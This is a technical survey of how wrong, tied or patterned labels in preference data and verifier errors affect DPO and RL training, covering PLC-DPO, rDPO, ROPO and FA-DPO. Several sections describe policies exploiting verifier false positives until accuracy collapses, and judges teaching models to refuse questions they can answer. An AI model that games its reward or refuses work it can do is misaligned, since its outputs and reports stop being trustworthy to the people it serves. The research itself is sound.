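Chen and colleagues tested the tie models on Chinese-to-English and French-to-English translation and on summarizing Reddit posts. For translation, they took two pairs from the 32 translations of each source sentence, so half of the training pairs were ties. The clear pair was the best and worst translations, and the tied pair was the two different translations with the closest automatic scores. Ordinary DPO requires a winner in every pair, so for ties they chose the translation with the higher score.

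For summarization, they first trained a DPO model on all the pairs and then marked the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

The table shows the best score for Chinese-to-English translation and the share of summaries that a reward model scored higher than human-written ones. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The summarization columns show the run whose distance was closest to 10.

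| Training | Translation score | Distance | Summaries preferred | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 | 18.2 | 57.8% | 7.6 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 67.2% | 9.9 |

The first row leaves out a run that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the human ones.

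Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance and kept the policy closer to the reference. The tie models avoided this loss, and in translation they matched the best score at less than half the distance from the reference. The size of the effect is uncertain. In French-to-English translation, the best scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of one another. The summarization test used only 256 posts, so each percentage has a margin of error of about six points.

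The trained policy stays closer to the reference policy because, under the DPO objective, the best policy keeps the reference's odds between two answers when their margin is zero.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the winners of the summarization ties carried any information. Swapping every winner raised the share of preferred summaries from 58.6% to 60.9%, well within the margin of error. With the same β, the tie models reached 68.0% and 68.8%. The order of these pairs therefore seems to have been close to arbitrary, and training the model to learn any order made its summaries worse.

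The tie models were less accurate on clear pairs. When Chen and colleagues used the margins to classify new pairs, the Rao-Kupper model classified 75% of clear pairs correctly, compared with 87% for DPO trained on clear pairs. However, it recognized 72% of ties, compared with 33% for DPO.

### TODO

TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, uses the Rao-Kupper formulas with a smaller threshold, α = 0.5, so equally good items tie about 24% of the time. They drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and counted answers with equal GPT-4 scores as ties. The table shows Mistral-7B's average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and its score on MT-Bench, where a GPT-4 model scores conversations out of 10.

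| Share of ties | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, TODO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 65.6% | 67.4% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but its largest lead on the benchmarks came with no ties in the data, so modelling ties cannot explain that lead. The likely cause is the threshold, which also applies to clear pairs and means that a wider margin is needed to reach the same loss. On MT-Bench, both methods got worse as ties replaced clear pairs. DPO's benchmark average rose by more than four points when 10% of the pairs were ties and fell again at 30%, which is hard to explain except as instability in training. With Llama 3 8B, TODO led by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on the benchmarks.

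Human-labelled ties give better evidence that ties themselves can help. Using votes by chatbot users, Guo and colleagues found that including 17% ties raised TODO's accuracy on test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5% but lowered DPO's from 77.5% to 76.3%.

### PLC-DPO

The methods so far need someone to mark the ties. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates them during training. It assumes that every label is in one of three hidden states: clean, flipped or tied. The policy's own margin serves as the evidence. Each training step works as follows:

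1. Calculate each pair's DPO margin m and standardise it: z = (m − running mean) / running standard deviation. The running values follow recent batches.
2. Give each state a score: z / 0.55 for clean, −z / 0.55 for flipped and −|z| / 1.15 for tied, each plus a constant. A softmax function turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1. The weights count as fixed during the step, so the policy cannot reduce its loss by changing them.
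3. Calculate the corrected loss, which is the weighted sum of −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied.
4. Mix the corrected loss with the ordinary DPO loss. During a warm-up, the first 7% of training, only the DPO loss counts. Later, the share of the corrected loss rises to at most 0.85 × C, where C is a confidence gate:

C = [(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

The table shows the weights if the constants in step 2 are equal.

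| z | Clean | Flipped | Tied | Maximum share of corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 76% |

With these constants, the gate closes at z = 0, where the evidence for a tie is strongest, so the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss with its invented winner. Standardising can also give a high flipped weight to a pair whose label the policy agrees with. If margins average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1 and a flipped weight of 0.91.

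The tied state's loss equals the flipped loss when m is positive and the clean loss when m is negative, so it always pushes the policy away from the answer it currently favours. This overlap with the other two states may explain why the tied state contributes little. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

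Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO trained on the same data. The next-best method, a loss designed for noisy labels, reached 55.5%. PLC-DPO averaged 74.3% on one dataset and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, but only 50.6% and 50.2% on two cleaner datasets, where it was no better than DPO.

To test ties directly, Cho and colleagues replaced some UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored answers and picked the winners at random.

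| Share of injected ties | PLC-DPO's lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 |
| 5% | 10.7 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 20% | 14.4 |
| 30% | 18.5 |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew, though not steadily. DPO was trained on the same altered data in each row, so the lead may have grown because PLC-DPO handled the ties well, DPO got worse, or both.

PLC-DPO did not identify the injected ties reliably. Cho and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen injected tie has a more suspicious weight than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The clean and flipped weights each scored 0.66, while the tied weight, which should have been the best guide, scored only 0.62. The tied weight averaged 0.094 on injected ties and 0.084 on other pairs.

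The check against human disagreement on MultiPref gave a similar result. Pairs with split votes had an average tied weight of 0.090, between the figures given earlier for unanimous pairs and for pairs that most annotators called ties. The three averages are in the right order, but the differences between them are too small to sort individual pairs.

Training may also reinforce the policy's errors, since the policy's margins determine which labels to reverse. One test was reassuring: with 20% of labels reversed at random, the average flipped weight was 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. Extending the warm-up to 30% of training barely changed how well the weights separated the two groups. The flipped weight also predicted which labels a separate reward model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.78. But that reward model was also used to judge the win rates, so any bias it shares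 with the policy would raise both the AUROC and the win rates.

Reversing labels on hard pairs gave a more worrying result. With 5% of labels reversed, the average flipped weight was 0.07 on the reversed pairs and 0.28 on the rest, so PLC-DPO was more likely to reinforce a wrong label than a right one. The reversed pairs had the higher average weight only when the share of reversed labels reached 30% (0.55, compared with 0.43 on the rest).

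## What happens when label errors follow a pattern

When labels are flipped at random, most labels for any pair are still correct, so a model that averages over enough of them still learns the right order. A systematic error can make most labels wrong for one kind of pair. Averaging then produces the wrong order, and more data increases the model's confidence in it.

### Two datasets with the same noise rate

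Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of answer pairs for ten kinds of question, one of them medical, and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. In one copy of the data, a fault flips a random 10% of the labels. In another copy, a script swaps the chosen and rejected columns when it reads the file that holds all the medical questions. This flips every medical label and no others, which is also 10% of the total. The table shows what a reward model would learn from unlimited data if it could recognize a medical question.

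| | Random flips | Medical labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the better answer, medical questions | 82% | 10% |
| Labels for the better answer, other questions | 82% | 90% |
| Learned margin, medical questions | 1.52 | −2.20 |
| Learned margin, other questions | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement with new labels from the same source | 82% | 90% |

The last row could mislead the developer. The second reward model looks better on held-out labels from the same copy, even though it gets every medical pair wrong and the first gets none wrong.

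Collecting more labels per pair helps only in the first copy. A single label on a medical pair is wrong 18% of the time in the first copy, where the flips are random, and 90% of the time in the second. With five labels per pair, the majority is wrong 4% of the time in the first copy and 99% in the second. With 25 labels, the majority is almost never wrong in the first copy and almost always wrong in the second.

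The pattern does this damage only because the model can represent it. If the script had swapped the columns for questions whose serial number ended in 7, nothing in the text would set those questions apart, and the flips would act like random ones. The learned order for one kind of question reverses once more than half of its labels are wrong, so an average noise rate of 10% can reverse the order on almost a fifth of all questions when the errors are concentrated there.

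A policy trained on the second reward model learns the reversed order. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the worse medical answer nine times as often as the better one. The damage stays within medical questions because the policy does not choose what people ask. Errors that depend on the answer can spread, because training changes which answers the policy gives. Suppose a judge overrates a feature that only 2% of answers have. The judge is rarely wrong at first, but its error rate rises as training makes the feature more common.

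### Patterns in real labels

According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), noise in preference data typically depends on the pair, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, by Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), shows what such a pattern can look like by comparing judges with people. The study used 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions to estimate how much citations, length and content each influenced the choice. Length had no significant effect on researchers' choices, but two of the four judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers. Researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival, and the judge Skywork was 12.8 points less likely. Adding an instruction meant to counter length bias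 left at least 97% of the judges' verdicts unchanged.

If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, some of these judges' errors depend on features that a reward model can easily detect. The reward model can therefore learn a judge's preference for such features along with what the judge gets right.

People's errors can also be biased in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labellers whose state while working shifts their judgement on certain prompts. For example, suppose 30% of the labels come from tired people, who pick the more confident of two equally good answers 70% of the time instead of 50%. The overall probability of picking the confident answer rises to 56%, which gives the pair a margin of 0.24 when the correct margin is zero. Even this small margin would lead a policy trained with β = 0.1 to multiply the odds of the confident answer by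 11.

Some patterned errors do little harm by standard measures. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, feature-dependent flips biased the direction that DPO learned, but the distance between the learned and true preference weights averaged 67% of the true weights' size, compared with 63% for random flips. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that reward models stayed about as accurate when the ratings behind their labels shifted systematically. A shift that affects all ratings alike can leave most pairs in the same order. The harm therefore depends on whether the pattern reverses some recognizable group of pairs, and an average over all pairs can hide this.

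### What a model inherits from its judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) distinguishes errors that stay with one question from errors that spread. Yue and Vance ran 814 rounds of reinforcement learning on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

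Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about as many new ones. The graders included an answer key, five open judges that saw no reference answer, and artificial graders whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand. At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tried stricter settings. At the strictest, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

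**Errors on single answers barely carried over to new questions.** One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule that no model could detect. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, so the models had memorized which wrong answers it rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, no more than chance. The table shows how much of each error's effect on training questions carried over to new ones.

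| Grader's error | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

Training on single answers marked by a grader that knew the correct ones also did little for new questions, correcting only about one extra answer per hundred.

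**Label errors on one kind of question affect other questions of that kind.** The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and a strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training set, but after training it refused to name 98% of them. It refused to name only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the refused cases, so training had not erased most of the answers.

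Strictness caused part of this loss. When a grader rejected correct answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall refusal rate, Llama still refused about half of the former-state capitals. To remove the effect of strictness, Yue and Vance then copied a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Its overall refusal rate was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the loss.

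A majority vote of five judges did not help. The vote told right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but when Yue and Vance made it equally strict, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. Llama then refused 95% of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%. The judges made the same mistakes, as in Hossain and colleagues' tests. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

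The trained model also treated former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. The judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The trained model's refusal rates were 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

These results cover short questions and fairly small models, with two to six runs in most comparisons. Yue and Vance also tried a different task, in which models learn when to refuse a request. The judges' rejections in that task did not cluster in categories, so it could not show whether clustered errors spread.

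### What carries over to preference pairs

Yue and Vance's graders scored single answers, but training compared eight answers to the same question, so the rewards also implied preferences. When the judge rejected "Belgrade" as the capital of Yugoslavia, that answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5. This has the same effect as a reversed pair in which "I don't know" is the chosen answer. A preference dataset with 11 such pairs should also push a policy toward "I don't know", since DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Datasets that pair refusals with attempted answers, such as Franzone and colleagues' legal pairs, are the most exposed to this problem.

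The result does not apply to pairs in which both items attempt an answer. If a judge underrates all answers about former states, both scores fall and their difference stays about the same, so the bias cancels, as the prompt-dependent term does in the derivation of DPO. Likewise, a judge that underrates every document for one type of query does not change the order of the documents in a pair. The patterns to look for in pairs are those that distinguish one item from the other, such as length, confidence or the style of a particular model. The stronger-model assumption builds one of these patterns into every label.

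The study's finding about isolated errors is harder to apply elsewhere. These errors barely affected performance on new questions, but the runs included a penalty that kept each model close to its starting point. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, DPO on pairs with 40% random flips did little better than guessing, so developers can't assume that scattered errors in pairs are harmless.

A stored set of pairs has fixed labels, so training a policy on it with DPO cannot expose new mistakes by the judge. Reinforcement learning against a judge, a verifier or a reward model keeps producing new answers to score, and some of them will expose errors that no one saw in the original data.

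### Random errors in a verifier

The simplest case of such training uses a verifier that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The policy writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. As before, let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. If errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever both have in common, which leaves the gap between them:

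J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Errors multiply the training signal by J. With a = 20% and b = 10%, the signal is 70% of its full strength. If both rates equal ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink preferences.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this means for a whole training run. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. In their simplified model, p changes at the rate

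−η · (J / σ(p)) · p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Suppose half the answers are wrong and a = b = 25%. Then J is 0.5 and the standard deviation is the same as for a perfect verifier, so the policy improves at exactly half the normal speed. With unlimited training it would still reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

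Real training runs are finite. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiments, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. J alone therefore does not determine the score. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also turn a delay into a permanent loss, because the policy then settles at a point that depends on J.

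### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

The formula for J treats the two error rates as constants. If errors depend on the content of the answer, the policy can change those rates by writing different answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that this matters more than the verifier's initial error rate.

| Verifier error | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, and lower final accuracy in short or penalized runs |
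| Rejects correct answers with some avoidable feature | Slower learning, until the policy avoids the feature |
| Accepts wrong answers that the policy can learn to produce | Accuracy stalls or collapses |
| Is wrong about particular questions in ways the policy cannot exploit | Little change, or a gradual loss |

The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and built known faults into the verifier. With a perfect verifier, the models improved from about 20% to 90% correct. Systematic false negatives and moderate random errors both delayed this progress but hardly changed the final result. Even a verifier that at first rejected nearly all correct answers caused only a longer delay, because the models learned to present their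 answers in a form it accepted.

Systematic false positives were far more harmful. Gupta and Joshi compare two runs in which the verifier accepted any answer with a certain surface feature. The runs differed only in what that feature was. One ended at 64.3% accuracy and the other at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the feature tend to be correct. They measure this by the average advantage such answers would have under a perfect verifier. When half of all answers to a question are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 80% of the answers with the feature are correct, their average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, but if only 30% are correct, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

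When the average is positive, the policy learns the feature along with some correct reasoning. Soon almost every answer has the feature and earns the full reward, so right and wrong answers score the same, J falls to about zero, and learning stalls. When the average is negative and the feature is common from the start, the verifier rewards a habit that produces wrong answers, and accuracy collapses. If such a feature is rare at first, it usually disappears before it can do harm.

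A low initial error rate therefore does not guarantee good results. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted wrong answers both above and below the correct number, then removed the errors on one side. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because its remaining errors all pushed the model in one direction.

These faults were artificial, but some ordinary verifiers have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that led to collapse in 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics. In another study, a small model trained against a process reward model fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on school mathematics. Other false positives stayed harmless. Incomplete tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow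 during 800 steps, which suggests that the policy had found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### The finding that 40% of rewards can be wrong

Some experiments seem to show that label errors matter little. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random 40% of mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct, but it learned nothing when the rewards were reversed on 50% of questions.

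Those flips were random, however, so the result agrees with the formula. When 40% of rewards are flipped, J is 0.2, which is weak but positive, and at 50% it is zero. The model had no pattern to learn because nothing distinguished the questions with flipped rewards from the others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a verifier whose mistakes the policy can recognize or cause.

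The test was also poor at detecting wrong rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded typical reasoning phrases and ignored the answers, the same model's score peaked at 70.2% before falling. Much of the improvement must have come from drawing out skills the model already had, which does not require accurate rewards.

Tolerance varied between models as well. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiment, training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost the whole key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new questions, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

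Lv and colleagues' other experiment, which is closer to preference data, used reward models with different accuracies to train policies for open-ended questions. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4 percentage points, but beat the one trained with a 65% accurate model by 25. The weakest reward model's scores were also closer together, so its errors may not explain the whole gap.

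Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that training tolerates noisy labels. They rechecked a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed those and trained a Qwen mathematics model on only wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded only for formatting. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

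The wrong answers in that dataset came from the model itself, so using them as labels rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was much higher than with correct answers. Preference pairs carry a similar risk when the judge and the policy share misconceptions.

Zhu and Kang found comparable losses from ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a public dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

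## How training can correct for wrong labels

Checking labels by hand, as Zhu and Kang did for 600 database queries, is too slow for most preference datasets. Developers can instead change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage, or change the data by removing, replacing or adding labels. Every method depends on some knowledge of the errors or an assumption about them, and can fail badly when the assumption is false.

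### Losses for a known noise rate

Let L(m) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair with margin m. L(−m) is then the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell described in 2023, applies label smoothing, a weighted average of the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m)

With ε = 0.2, this loss is lowest at m = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Widening a pair's margin further raises the loss, which limits memorising. But smoothing does not undo the flips. In the earlier example, 90% of people prefer answer A and 20% of labels are flipped, so 74% of labels favour A. Smoothing lowers this to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64%, which moves the learned margin from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the correct margin of 2.20.

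Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it. They call the result robust DPO (rDPO):

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let m be the margin in the direction of the correct label. The formula uses m when the label is correct, with probability 1 − ε, and −m when it is flipped, with probability ε. The average loss is

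{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε) L(−m) − ε L(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two L(−m) terms cancel. The L(m) terms have a combined weight of (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator and leaves L(m). On average, the noisy labels therefore give the same loss as clean ones.

For example, at a margin of 1, L(1) is 0.313 and L(−1) is 1.313. With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is

- correct label: (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.02
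- flipped label: (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.65

The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the clean loss.

The rDPO loss on a single pair can be negative because it falls without limit as the margin grows. Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the loss equals L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2 this is L(m) − m/3, which is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −33 at a margin of 100. If a pair has many labels, the flipped ones limit the margin. If it has only one, rDPO gives a flexible policy an even stronger incentive than DPO to memorise that label, whether it is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee excludes this by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. They also find that rDPO still needs more pairs than training on clean labels, by the factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)² given earlier.

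The cDPO and rDPO losses are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) labels the cDPO formula, with its plus sign, as rDPO.

### A wrong guess of the noise rate

Suppose the developer assumes a noise rate e instead of the true rate ε. If a share q of the labels favours A, rDPO behaves as if the true preference were (q − e) / (1 − 2e). The table continues the example, in which q is 74%.

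| Assumed noise rate | Implied preference for A | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% (impossible) | Grows without limit |

Assuming too low a noise rate leaves the margin too small, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates it. Overestimating is more dangerous, because an overestimate of ten percentage points removes any limit on the margin. The order of the margins stays correct as long as the true and assumed rates are both below one half. Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right, but this is true only of the margins' size.

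Published figures are little help in choosing the rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the rate is 5% to 20% for most human annotation, while the studies that Liang and colleagues cite found 20% to 40%.

Even knowing the true rate of wrong labels may not be enough to correct for them. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the rDPO policy's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO, which smooths the labels, scored 0.83. The test favoured rDPO because the researchers had first removed every pair whose classifier scores differed by 0.1 or less. Smoothing was more useful for training a separate reward model. The resulting policy scored 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary loss and 0.94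 for the unbiased loss.

Later tests of rDPO were less favourable. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of labels and compared the trained policies with one trained by DPO on the original labels. Ordinary DPO won 40.7% of comparisons on average, rDPO 45.3% and cDPO 36.8%, although both corrections used the true flip rate. In an experiment by Nishimori and colleagues with 40% flips, rDPO with the true rate did no better than DPO. Since neither experiment relied on an estimated flip rate, a more likely reason for these results is that each pair had only one label, so nothing limited the margins on flipped pairs.

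### Losses that need no noise rate

Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating ε by using a symmetric loss, which is any loss ℓ for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K. With random flips, the average loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK

A loss L is symmetric if L(m) + L(−m) equals a constant K for every m, where m is the margin by which the model favours the response labelled as better. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric, with K equal to 1. If every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, and ε is below one half, flips only rescale the expected value of a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the same model minimises it with or without them. The DPO loss is not symmetric, because L(m) + L(−m) is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

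With the sigmoid loss, however, the model learns which answer is better but not by how much. The average loss keeps falling as A's margin grows, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the model ranks the answers correctly, the best policy under the penalized objective still improves on the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors that do not depend on content.

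ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines this idea with filtering. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy with a loss proportional to L(m) + α σ(−m). They set α to 14 in their main experiments, so the sigmoid loss dominates.
2. Remove the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each removed pair, sample new answers to the prompt and pair them with the original answers, always labelling the original as better. Keep the new pair with the lowest loss.

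The second step assumes that wrong labels have high losses. In one test with injected flips, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, compared with 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. Even with the ROPO loss, 40% of the removed pairs did not have a flipped label. The new labels in the third step are also proxies, because the policy's answer may be better than the original.

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. The loss function brought most of the benefit, raising Mistral-7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and adding new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

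### Losses that estimate which labels are wrong

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each label is right. Let η be the estimated reliability of the annotator, meaning the share of that person's labels that are correct. Each training step has three parts:

1. Calculate the probability that the label is right: w = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)].
2. Train the policy on w L(m) + (1 − w) L(−m), treating w as fixed.
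3. Move η towards the average w of the annotator's labels in the batch.

Suppose the annotator's estimated reliability, η, is 0.9 and the policy's margin is −3, so the policy strongly favours the answer that the annotator rejected. Then w, the estimated probability that the label is correct, is 0.31, and the gradient in the label's direction shrinks from 0.95 under DPO to 0.26. Cao and colleagues write that training turns towards the opposite answer when w is near zero, but by their formula the gradient reverses only if η is below 0.5.

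FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses the flip probability that they estimate from the content of each pair. Its loss is

−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

FA-DPO has the same gradient as RE-PO if ε equals 1 − η, but its flip probability depends on features such as length rather than on who labelled the pair. FA-DPO can therefore represent a judge that makes most of its mistakes on long answers.

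Xu and colleagues prove that the policy learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model learns the right probabilities if the policy is accurate. Neither proof covers the normal case, in which both start out wrong. In practice, they train the flip model in a warm-up before alternating between training the policy and the flip model. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%.

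The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin in the direction the label indicates, assuming a 20% flip probability for methods that use one. The overall scale of the values in a row matters little because the learning rate can compensate for it.

| Loss | Margin −3 (policy contradicts label) | Margin 0 | Margin 3 (policy agrees with label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
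| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROPO | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| RE-PO or FA-DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Under DPO, a label that contradicts the policy has 20 times as much influence on the update as one that agrees with it. The losses in the last three rows reduce this ratio to between one and about three. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but also slows its learning from correct labels on pairs it has misjudged. These losses therefore work best when the policy is already right about most pairs.

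### Results with injected and natural errors

Each row below compares one method with DPO on the same training pairs. "Natural" means that the researchers added no errors, so nobody knows how many labels were wrong.

| Method | Model | Training pairs | Errors | Measure | Method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | GPT-2 large | Film reviews | 40% injected, random | Sentiment score | 0.83 | 0.88 |
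| rDPO | GPT-2 large | Film reviews | 40% injected, random | Sentiment score | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid loss | Llama-3.2-3B | UltraFeedback | 40% injected, random | Win rate | 60.7% | 55.5% |
| ROPO | Mistral-7B | Reddit summaries | 40% injected, random | Win rate | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | Based on UltraFeedback | Natural | Win rate, adjusted for length | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| FA-DPO | Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 40% injected, by content | Accuracy on test pairs | 78.9% | 65.0% |

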